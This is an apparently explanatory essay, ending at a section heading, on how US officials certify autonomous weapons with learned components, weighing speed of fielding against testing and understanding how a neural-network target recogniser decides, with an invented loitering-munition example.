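# Certifying autonomous weapons quickly: speed of fielding and the demand to understand how the system decides

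## How an autonomous weapon is approved, and what it means to understand one

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Navies have used simple versions for decades, in guns that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react. Newer designs rely on learned components, which are parts of the system, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. A learned component can find a tank in a camera image, a task for which programmers never managed to write good rules. But its engineers cannot tell from the network's numerical weights why it classes one shape as a tank and another as a tractor, and each retraining can change which shapes it classes as which.

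Armed forces want these weapons soon. On 30 September 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that its planners aim for a first working version by 1 October 2027. Before any weapon reaches a unit, though, officials have to decide that the evidence about it is good enough, and people disagree about what that evidence should be. Some regard delay as the greater danger. Some would accept good test results within fixed limits, and others also want to know what goes on inside the network before anyone signs. The rules and quarrels of the United States are the best documented. (Its Department of Defense has used Department of War as a second name since September 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*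 explains, so both names occur in the documents.)

Certification is the collective name for these official decisions. Each is a finding, based on evidence, that units may use a system for a stated purpose under stated conditions. A weapon needs separate approvals from several offices, each of which considers a different question, and one missing approval can keep it out of use.

The example in this section is an invented loitering munition, a small aircraft that carries a warhead, circles over an area until it finds a target, and then dives on it. A soldier marks a box on the map, sets a time limit, and launches it. Its camera feeds a neural network, the recogniser, which has been trained on thousands of labelled images to pick out armoured vehicles. When the recogniser's score for an object passes a threshold, the munition attacks with no further input from the soldier. The manufacturer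 releases new software every two weeks. An update may be a small fix to the autopilot or a recogniser retrained because the enemy has started to hang nets over its vehicles.

### The approvals, step by step

Developmental testing comes first, while the design can still change. Engineers from the manufacturer and the service buying the weapon (the Army, say) test whether it meets its specification. For the munition, this means running the recogniser on images it was not trained on, flying the aircraft on a range and jamming its navigation. The programme's managers use these results to decide whether the design is ready to go on. The main US policy on such weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing the standards for this testing and evaluating it for the risk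 of failures.

In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use the weapon in conditions as close to combat as a range allows, with someone playing the enemy. Even if its recogniser meets its specification, a munition can fail this test because a tired crew cannot use it to hit tanks and spare ambulances. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a Pentagon official outside the services, approves the test plans for major acquisition programmes and for others on an oversight list, and judges whether these weapons have met the standard. A cheap munition may well fall outside the list. The service that wants it must still test it, but also judges whether it passes. Some of these roles may soon move for unmanned systems. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* names a new Pentagon portfolio office as the one to watch for developmental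 testing and a joint task force for operational testing.

A weapon safety review covers mishaps, especially those that endanger one's own side, such as a warhead arming in the launch tube or a battery catching fire in a truck. Safety engineers list the hazards under a military standard, 882E, and rate each by its severity and likelihood. Service officials then accept or refuse the remaining risk. Larger unmanned aircraft also need airworthiness approval, for which the service's engineers use design data and flight tests to judge whether the aircraft can fly safely over people and among other air traffic.

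In the legal review, government lawyers check that troops can use the weapon in accordance with the law of armed conflict. The directive requires this review for a modification as well as for a purchase, and the lawyers have to consider domestic as well as international law. They work from a description of the weapon, its intended use and the test data that exist by then. (How they should treat a weapon whose behaviour nobody can fully predict is a dispute of its own.)

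An authority to operate is permission to run a system on military networks. The official responsible for the cyber risk grants it after reviewing a package of security evidence, such as software inventories, scans and the results of attempted break-ins. An instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 adds to the records developers must keep. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified, a human must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, and the evidence package must list the models, versions and significant datasets used to write or test the software. An official could use that list to find out which AI tool helped write the munition's autopilot, but not what the recogniser has learned.

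Any one of these approvals can delay a weapon. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo of 28 September 2026 in which Hegseth set out to shorten the process for counter-drone weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that a corrected version followed in November. The department's announcement, published in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, lists authority to operate, radio spectrum, weapons safety and legal review as four separate barriers, and mentions authorities to operate that take months. Under the memo, a service may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. The memo does not cover the loitering munition.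 If a similar rule did, its effect would depend heavily on which changes counted as material, since the munition's configuration never lasts longer than two weeks.

### Directive 3000.09 and the senior review

Some weapons need a further approval from the top of the Pentagon, under a directive that dates from 2012 and whose current public text took effect on 25 January 2023. The directive requires a design that allows commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or demand a "human in the loop", though people often assume that it does. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, made both points before the 2023 revision. The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear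 in the 2023 text either.

The Department of Defense distinguishes three classes of weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. One example is a homing missile that a pilot fires at a chosen aircraft. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets by itself. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon, formally a sub-class of autonomous weapons, does the same, but a person monitors it and can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

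Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on what counts as selecting a target. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but "tanks of this model" is too general to be one. So if a soldier marks one column on a screen and the munition homes in on that column, it is semi-autonomous. If he draws a box on the map and sends it after any armoured vehicle inside, the same munition, with the same recogniser, is autonomous. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, would update these definitions but keep their structure. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of steps from sensor to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

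Autonomous weapons need senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sign both times. The third signatory is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding.

Before development, reviewers mostly see a design and plans. They have to verify that the weapon will complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or request more input from the operator. They also check that its targeting logic accounts for the risk to non-targets, that a test plan exists and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. Before fielding, they need evidence that testers have assessed performance under realistic conditions, including enemy attempts to defeat the weapon, and that developers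 can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The legal review must also be finished, and there must be operator training and a plan for monitoring changes in the environment, the data and the use of the weapon.

The testing must produce "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as anticipated against an adaptive enemy, keep to its limits and be robust. The directive doesn't quantify sufficient confidence, but it makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for having minimum thresholds of risk and reliability established. Under the directive, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still carrying out the mission. It explicitly does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could do by never firing.

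Four kinds of weapon need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles and ships, against sudden or massed attack, as long as they engage objects and not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against objects;
- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to objects.

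The exempt systems still go through ordinary acquisition approval and are subject to the testing rules. Cyber weapons, mines and unarmed platforms fall outside the directive altogether. The loitering munition fits none of the four exemptions because it searches for targets, is lethal and has an autonomous mode.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The waiver clause cites only the paragraph and the section that govern that review. The requirements for realistic testing and a legal review appear elsewhere in the directive, so on a plain reading they would still apply to a munition that received a waiver, but three senior officials would not meet to examine the results together.

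The directive is hard to apply to updates. A modified weapon needs a new senior review at both points if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ so substantially that they fall outside what the reviewers approved. The munition gets about 26 updates a year, and the directive contains no measure of "substantially", although a standing working group will advise a service that asks. Smaller changes made after initial operational testing also need testing, with automated tools and simulation wherever feasible, to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded.

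Whether a change leads to more tests depends largely on whether it adds a new "operating state" or alters how the system moves between states. These terms suit software whose modes an engineer can list, such as search, track, attack and abort. But a retrained recogniser can start to classify combine harvesters as tanks without changing any of these modes or the transitions between them. The general duty to test changes would cover that case, but the specific triggers might not apply.

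Little is publicly known about how the senior review works in practice. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) cites a 2019 finding by congressional researchers that no weapon was known to have gone through the review. It also cites a Pentagon official who would not discuss individual systems in January 2023. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson gave the same answer later that year, and its *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as still largely unforthcoming in June 2026. That same month, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, according to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting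 Military Targets*. If that is true of weapons as well as planning software, the reviewers have had few machine-learning weapons to practise on before fielding, but outsiders cannot check this.

### NSPM-11 and the missing revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a rewrite. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets policy for AI across the military and the intelligence agencies, and came five months after a Pentagon memo that called for an "AI-first" force. Its policy rests on four pillars:

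- Adoption: agencies are to remove unnecessary barriers and get the most advanced models to their people without delay.
- Adaptation: they are to take commercial or open-source technology from many suppliers, and to customise or build their own where that does not serve.
- Assurance: AI systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, with rigorous testing to back this up.
- Accountability: agencies may not use AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance, and commanders stay responsible for keeping to this.

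Under the assurance pillar, no company may have the power to disable a system that forces depend on, or to change it materially, without the government's knowledge and approval. The munition's manufacturer therefore could not send a retrained recogniser to the front every second Monday unless the government approved each update. This again makes it important to specify which changes are material.

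The memorandum sets two deadlines that affect certification. The Secretary of War had 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue an updated Directive 3000.09, and must review it every year after that. CSIS notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The Secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI in national security. The President's science adviser and the National Cyber Director are to review these methods before they are published "where appropriate", so part of them may stay secret.

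No report of a published update to the directive had appeared by early December 2026, and Vincent's article of 2 December on the new command mentions none. For now, the 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can read. The Pentagon may have missed the date, or it may have revised the text without releasing it. NDTV reports that officials withheld related doctrine in April 2026, when they approved new principles for choosing targets without disclosing them. These principles envision systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor. Congress has meanwhile taken up the subject. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes the once obscure directive as the centre of the argument in Washington, and Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel has approved provisions of its own.

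### Three things called understanding

Almost everyone in this debate agrees that people should understand an autonomous weapon before they use it, but they do not all mean the same thing by "understand".

Understanding an autonomous weapon can mean being able to predict what it will do. In this sense, a commander understands a munition if she can say before launch roughly how many of the tanks in the target area it will hit, and how often it will hit something else, in that terrain and weather. Understanding can also mean being able to explain an attack afterwards. An officer investigating why a munition struck a school bus wants to know what the system detected and why it attacked. A third meaning is knowing how the network works internally, including what it represents between input and output and which of these representations drive the decision.

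Testers can predict how the munition will behave without understanding how it decides. Suppose its developers took most of their training pictures on ranges with soft ground, where every tank had left a trail behind it. The recogniser has mostly learned to respond to a pair of parallel track marks that end at something box-shaped, but nobody knows this. The test ranges also have soft ground, and there the munition finds 95 tanks in 100 and almost never targets anything else. The testers can therefore predict its behaviour accurately on such ground.

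The developers also have a tool that shades the parts of a picture that counted most towards a decision. The shading covers the vehicle and some of the ground next to it. When an investigator asks why the munition struck, they point to the shading and tell him that the munition recognised the hull and the turret. He finds this convincing, but it is not how the munition made the decision.

Then the unit moves to a town with paved roads. Tanks leave no marks on asphalt, and the munition flies past them. On a building site at the edge of town, tracked excavators have left track marks in the mud. The predictions fail, and the test results gave no warning because every test took place on soft ground.

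Suppose a researcher had examined the network beforehand, found the internal feature that responds to track marks, and shown that most detections vanish when she switches it off. She would know a decisive part of the mechanism and see at once that paved roads are a problem. But someone would still have to fly the munition in the town to learn how many tanks in 100 it finds there, because that number depends on how many tanks cut across the verges, on the light, and on whether the enemy rakes over the track marks.

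The directive mainly emphasizes prediction. A weapon has to function as anticipated, and officials test it to find out whether it does. A few clauses also call for people to understand the weapon. The Department of Defense requires designs to use appropriate technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". The weapons must also comply with the department's ethical principles for AI, one of which, "Traceable", calls for relevant personnel to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, how it was developed and how it operates. Operators and commanders must be trained to understand the functioning, capabilities and limitations of the weapon's autonomy.

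None of these clauses specifies how deep the understanding must be. The directive's glossary defines "operating state" and "target selection" but neither "transparent" nor "explainable". A manufacturer could argue that good records of the training data and the design process satisfy the rule, even if nobody has looked inside the network. A critic could reply that people don't have an appropriate understanding of a recogniser if they don't know that it responds to track marks. The manufacturer's reading seems more natural, since the principle mentions methodologies, data sources, design procedures and documentation. The clause on explainable technology is also missing from the list of things that the senior reviewers verify, and is covered only by a general item on consistency with the ethical principles and the strategy that implements them.

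There is some evidence that such principles only loosely constrain actual projects. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects and published the results in October 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, which grew out of the ethical principles. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said that the tenets are a memo and not a department instruction. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The ethical principles also carry more force for weapons because the directive incorporates them. Still, the officials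 surveyed are the people who would have to produce the evidence that a system is understood.

NSPM-11 introduces new terms, including controllability, which the White House defines as being able to observe how a system runs and what results, and to intervene with corrections where needed. A screen, a log and an abort button can provide that even if no one can see how the network reaches its decisions. But a usable abort button is hard to provide for a munition that dives within seconds of a detection. Reliability means performing as required under given conditions, and robustness includes holding up outside the intended ones. The track-mark recogniser is reliable on soft ground but not robust, because it fails in the paved town.

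Steerability, unlike the others, has no equivalent phrase in the 2023 directive. The memorandum defines it as being able to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues the objectives it has been given. This can be less demanding than it sounds. Developers shape a network's internal behaviour every time they retrain it, usually without knowing what they have changed, and judge the result by its outputs. If that is enough, the munition's manufacturer demonstrates steerability every two weeks. But an official might want evidence that the internal behaviour itself serves the objective of finding tanks. High test scores would not provide that evidence. Someone would have to examine the network's internals, and a network that recognises track marks rather than tanks would fail.

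The memorandum does not specify which kind of evidence of steerability counts. It orders agencies to prioritize research on steerability, which suggests that its drafters did not think the problem was solved. The revised directive must be consistent with the assurance pillar, which requires steerability. Whoever writes the directive will have to decide what would prove that a weapon is steerable, or leave that decision to the officials who approve each weapon.

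## The case that delay is the greater danger

People who want autonomous weapons approved quickly start from the fact that a weapon still waiting for approval protects nobody. Their argument has three steps.

Advocates of faster certification point first to how quickly the enemy adapts. In Ukraine both armies change their drones, radio frequencies and tactics within weeks or months, so a munition may be useless by the time officials finish certifying it. When Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, he complained that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Ryan (2026), in *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, as saying that better technology sometimes exists before an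 army has finished buying the previous generation.

While a weapon is being tested, soldiers fight without it, and some of them die because they don't have it. If a loitering munition would have destroyed the tanks that are firing into a trench, every month of testing leaves the people in that trench under fire. Nobody writes an accident report about their deaths, because nothing malfunctioned. An official can expect an investigation for approving a munition that then hits an ambulance, but not for asking for four more months of trials.

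Waiting is less cautious than it looks, because it also causes deaths. Officials should weigh these against the deaths that a faulty weapon would cause. It seems hard to deny, even for someone who distrusts autonomous weapons, that enough avoidable deaths would justify ending a nearly finished test programme early and fielding the weapon.

### Weighing the losses

In its simplest form, the comparison sets the loss per month of delay, times the number of months, against the probability that the early weapon fails badly, times the harm it would then do. Testing rarely removes the whole risk, though, so what matters is how far it lowers the probability. Someone who only wants to minimise expected losses should field the weapon now if

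D × T > (P₀ − P₁) × H

where D is the loss per month that the weapon would prevent, T is the number of months that further testing takes, P₀ and P₁ are the probabilities of a serious failure without and with that testing, and H is the harm of such a failure.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the munition would save ten lives a month and that another test campaign takes six months. The campaign would cut the probability of a serious failure from 20% to 5%, and a failure would kill 100 people. Waiting then costs 60 lives, while the tests save 15 in expectation. A failure would have to kill more than 400 people before waiting made sense. But other inputs give other answers:

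| Change to the example | Lives lost by waiting | Expected lives saved by testing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 15 | Field now |
| The flaw affects many units and kills 1,000 | 60 | 150 | Test first |
| Testing takes one month | 10 | 15 | Test first |
| The early munition often misses and saves only two lives a month | 12 | 15 | Test first |
| The flaw kills 1,000, but tests only cut its probability from 20% to 18% | 60 | 20 | Field now |

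The harm of a failure usually affects the result most, because estimates of it can differ by a factor of a hundred, far more than the length of a test campaign can vary. The last row supports the case for speed, since a test that seldom finds the flaw may not be worth a six-month delay. The formula also lets one soldier saved offset one civilian killed by mistake, which many governments would not accept.

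An enemy who adapts changes D over time. Suppose the enemy alters the look of its vehicles every six weeks, and the recogniser fails on them until developers retrain it. If approving each update takes two weeks, the munition is out of date at least a third of the time. If approval takes six weeks, each update arrives just as it stops working. A critic could grant that this seems the most persuasive version of the case for speed. It applies to later updates at least as much as to the first approval.

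Janis Kazocins, a former national security adviser to Latvia's president, draws a similar conclusion in CityNews' *Drone warfare is evolving faster than armies can adapt, experts warn* (2026). He warns NATO countries against filling warehouses with today's best drones and wants them to buy a service that keeps developing. The case against delay is weaker for a one-off purchase. If the enemy will permanently defeat a munition after six weeks of use, then delay, however long the tests last, can lose at most the lives the munition would have saved in those six weeks, about 14 in the example.

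### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth has decided for his whole department that delay is the greater danger. On 9 January 2026 he signed an AI strategy, one of three memoranda the department issued that day (Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, 2026). The strategy calls on the department's leaders to acknowledge that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026).

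The strategy does not define alignment. AI researchers generally use the word for how well a system pursues the aims people intended for it, and by that definition a recogniser that looks for track marks is imperfectly aligned. The sentence gives no quantities, and it covers office software as well as battle management. Hegseth asserts that the left side of the formula is always larger. That is plausible for a program that drafts e-mails, where a failure does little harm, but for a munition it depends on the numbers. More charitably, he may want a presumption in favour of speed, to correct for officials being blamed for accidents and never for delay.

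Seven "pace-setting projects" had six months to give users a first demonstration, and their leaders report progress monthly. One of them, Swarm Forge, pairs elite units with technology companies to try out and scale up new ways of fighting with AI. Another, Open Arsenal, is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". The department also wants to deploy the newest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release, and will make this a primary criterion when it buys models. Hegseth orders measurements of deployment speed, cycle time, use and effect on the mission, but in the public text he doesn't order any of failures or unintended engagements.

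A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in a statute and can send other obstacles up for immediate resolution. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not statute, so the board could perhaps waive parts of it, though the strategy doesn't mention the directive. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who already oversees test standards and reliability thresholds under the directive, runs the board and so must now also remove barriers.

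Hegseth presented the strategy on 12 January in a speech at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas. Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, quotes him as saying that barriers to test and evaluation, contracting, data sharing and network approvals are "now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Commanders routinely weigh operational risks against each other, so this wording treats delay as a risk they can weigh against enemy fire or a faulty fuse.

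It is less clear what he counts as a barrier. He may mean barriers to testing, such as a shortage of ranges or a queue for test-plan approval, and removing those would produce more evidence sooner. But the strategy's list of blockers ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that its drafters see some of the testing and certification rules themselves as barriers.

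### How fast the enemy adapts

Most of the evidence for urgency comes from Ukraine. CityNews reports that a French parliamentary committee found each side takes six weeks on average to counter a new technology on the battlefield. Kazocins describes how Ukrainian forces learned to detect Russian drones by sound and shoot them down with heavy machine guns, and how the Russians responded by flying the drones 400 metres higher, out of range.

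Other estimates are longer. Gândul's *Dronele termice de pe frontul ucrainean, semnal de alarmă pentru NATO* summarises an analysis by the journalist David Axe, who cites two specialists. Samuel Bendett of the research organisation CNA puts the cycle at two weeks to three months. The war correspondent David Kirichenko says it usually takes a few months, and that changing radio frequencies can take weeks. Axe's example is the fog of November 2025, which blinded the cameras of most Ukrainian drones and let Russian vehicles break through near Pokrovsk. Ukraine then fitted thermal cameras to many of its drones. Russian gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day at the start of December and had fallen to 4 by the end of the year. Axe credits the cameras, although a winter offensive can also slow for other reasons.

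The six weeks are counted from when a weapon reaches the battlefield, and the enemy has nothing to counter while a munition is still on a test range. Showing that late weapons are useless requires cases in which the target itself changed in the meantime, such as Russia's jet-powered drones. Defence24's *Race for the skies* reports that a Ukrainian state competition in April 2024 asked for interceptors that could hit targets flying at up to 150 km/h. Outlook India's *Russia’s Jet-Powered Drones Surge, Exposing Ukraine’s Air-Defence Gap* reports, citing Ukrainian military data seen by Reuters, that Russia launched about 450 drones flying at 240 to 500 km/h in June 2026 and about 2,850 in August. An interceptor that only just met the 2024 requirement would have been too slow for any of them.

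But that requirement was already two years old, and Ukraine's response took months. At the start of the summer its defences stopped 50 to 60% of the jet drones. By December they stopped 77.4%, according to Ukrainian General Staff figures in *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026). So changing frequencies and flight heights takes weeks, while new airframes take months. Retraining a recogniser is probably one of the faster changes, since it doesn't require a new aircraft.

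When jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, the drone is lost unless it can finish the attack by itself. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*, Michael Horowitz, Erin Dumbacher and Lauren Kahn list greater autonomy against jamming among the innovations that reversed recent Russian gains. Russia's record is weaker support for autonomous weapons in particular. The jet drones show gains in speed and numbers, and Defence24 describes Russia's Lancet munitions as receiving target coordinates from reconnaissance drones, which doesn't require them to choose a target.

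The argument that China makes delay dangerous rests largely on Hegseth's word. At an Army convention in October, he spoke of a near-peer rival's military build-up as perhaps the largest in history, and TRT Haber took him to mean China in *ABD Savunma Bakanı Hegseth*. Even if he is right about the build-up, its size does not show how quickly China fields autonomous weapons or how much it tests them.

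Many of the people who press for speed would also profit from it. CityNews's report opens with an interceptor that a company was demonstrating to possible buyers, and the Ukrainian figures come from a government that needs foreign weapons. War on the Rocks' *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?* (2025) has three authors, two of whom are executives of Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor, and declare a commercial interest. According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, Hegseth has chosen Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril, to help lead a study of future warfare due in January 2027. These interests don't make their arguments wrong. The Senate Appropriations Committee, which doesn't sell weapons, also criticises the slow purchase of new technology and the slow use of lessons from modern battlefields in its *Explanatory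 Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

### The April doctrine and the new command

The same reasoning also appears in the military's targeting doctrine. A new chapter on the future in the unpublished April 2026 revision states that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". NDTV, which reported this passage, also reports that the doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" that call for clear ethical guidelines. The doctrine does not supply those guidelines. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision drew on exercises, wargames and a forecast of future conditions. It is therefore good evidence of what planners expect, but weaker evidence that their expectations are correct.

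Hegseth wants the Autonomous Warfare Command to make rapid adaptation permanent. On 30 September 2026 he created Project Agincourt, which has a year to prepare the command. Its leaders, Pentagon Defense Innovation Unit director Owen West and Navy SEAL senior chief Max Strasiser, are to try out "warfighting acquisition", in which soldiers, engineers and companies work together in short cycles and commanders near the front have more say over purchases. Realistic exercises and, when possible, combat will show which systems to buy in quantity, Military Times reports. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth said two weeks later that each service would set up a component of the command.

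The command did not yet exist in early December 2026. A memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, sets dates on the way to the October 2027 target:

- 4 December 2026: guidance to the forces, including on careers in robotics
- 31 December 2026: talks with Congress about the command's powers
- 7 January 2027: a nominee for commander

The legal basis for the new combatant command is unsettled. Vincent writes that creating one requires a statute, but according to the National Law Review, the president can do so under existing law, though the command's special budget and buying powers may need legislation. A Senate committee's bill would authorise a similar command with authority over its own operational testing, so the organisation that wanted the weapons would also evaluate them. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* casts doubt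 on whether Congress will support the command.

### Where the case is weakest

The formula assumes that a weapon fielded early works and saves lives from the first day. In early July 2026 Ukraine's military gathered manufacturers to test new interceptors against the jet drones. Several became hard to control at speeds that sometimes exceeded 400 km/h, and others crashed into fields and forests, two people familiar with the test told Reuters. If Ukraine had sent those interceptors straight to its air defences, they would have saved few people and used up money and crews. Some suppliers also doubt the technology itself. NDTV reports that Anthropic, whose AI runs on the Pentagon's classified networks, fell out with the department partly because it considers the technology too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons.

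West and Strasiser reply that they want better evidence, not less of it. They wrote to industry in October that "evidence will decide outcomes" and that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. In The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role*, they add that "urgency does not excuse imprecision". On this view, engineers learn more from a month with a fighting unit than from a year on a range. Ukraine's experience partly supports this, since its interception rate recovered within months of the failed test. But a test exposed that problem, and an interceptor crashing into a forest is easy to see. Combat is a poor test for mistakes that nobody notices. If a munition mistakes an excavator for a tank, it destroys itself along with the excavator,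 and its unit may record a hit.

Advocates of speed also tend to assume that failures stay local. A loose wire affects one drone, but ten thousand munitions with the same recogniser share its blind spots, and an enemy who discovers one can exploit it along the whole front. Even a few munitions could do great harm if they struck the forces of a country that is not at war. Advocates can answer that the first batches will be small and that engineers will correct faults within days. Project Agincourt would also let each regional commander choose a different mix of systems, which should make them less likely to all fail together. This helps only if the systems differ internally, and drones from different factories can run the same software. The faster a successful system spreads, the less time anyone has to find its flaws while the batch is still small.

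Finally, T includes only the months that certification adds. If the factory cannot deliver before October, finishing the tests in June rather than September saves no lives. For the Pentagon's drone plans, money may be the tighter constraint. The Pentagon has requested $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in fiscal year 2027, up from $226 million, according to The National's *Pentagon to form new autonomous warfare command for drones* (2026). But MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that $53.6 billion for drone production is in a separate $350 billion budget package. The chair of the House Armed Services Committee has said the package "is not going to happen", according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’*. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous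 command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the new command's start-up money also depends on such a package. Senate appropriators offer $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone work.

Hegseth's supporters can point out that he is attacking other delays too, since his list of blockers includes contracting and hiring. They can also say that he should start with what he controls, because he can shorten a review with a signature but cannot pass a budget. That is a good reason to look for waste in certification, but it does not show that certification accounts for most of the delay.

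## The case for certifying tested behaviour within fixed limits

Many testers and engineers agree with Hegseth that certification takes too long, but they want to speed up the tests rather than drop them. They would certify a weapon based on how it behaves in tests, and only for the conditions those tests covered. Officials would not need to know how the neural network decides, as long as simpler equipment keeps it within fixed limits.

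A weapon's operating envelope is the set of conditions for which officials approve it. For the loitering munition, the envelope might be limited to attacks on armoured vehicles in open farmland, in daylight, within 30 minutes of launch, and with jamming no worse than the testers tried. A unit could not use it in a town until someone had tested it in towns. Under this rule, the munition would never have flown over the paved roads where it failed, and nobody would have needed to know about the track marks to prevent that failure.

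### What a service would have to prove

Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that Directive 3000.09 already works roughly this way. His Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, and he describes the senior review as a simple checklist based on existing rules. A service has to prove that an autonomous weapon works and that troops can use it lawfully, as it would for any other weapon. His article doesn't discuss the directive's clauses on explainable technology.

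Horowitz expects this proof to be easier on what he calls "cleaner" battlefields. An algorithm that recognises enemy ships or aircraft is easier to test than one that has to judge whether a person is a combatant. He considers an autonomous tank one of the hardest cases because it could meet many kinds of targets and surroundings. He expects it would have closer human oversight and a narrower mission.

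Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposes a stricter standard in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019). Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons usually demand "meaningful human control", but Cummings argues that this often leaves the decision to a frightened person with a few seconds to make it. In 1994, American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters and killed all 26 people aboard. One investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident.

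Cummings would put the human judgement earlier, in what she calls "meaningful human certification". A senior decision-maker would certify that the target is legitimate, and engineers and the military would certify that the weapon can identify and engage such a target. Cummings thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this standard for fixed targets such as buildings and bridges. For targets that move or appear suddenly, a weapon would have to be significantly better than humans in similar circumstances. In 2019 she believed that no vision system based on machine learning came close, and she wrote that engineers did not know how to predict when one would misidentify an object. Image recognition has improved since then, but her standard doesn't depend on the state of the technology.

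Comparing error rates with those of humans ignores the kind of mistake, though. Suppose human crews attack the wrong vehicle five times in 100 and the munition does so twice. The munition passes, even if both times it attacks an ambulance in plain view that no human would have attacked. Cummings could reply that two wrong attacks are still better than five. But commanders can plan for the mistakes of tired soldiers because they have long experience of them, and they have no such experience of a munition that attacks things for reasons nobody would guess.

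### Pilots, dogs and medicines

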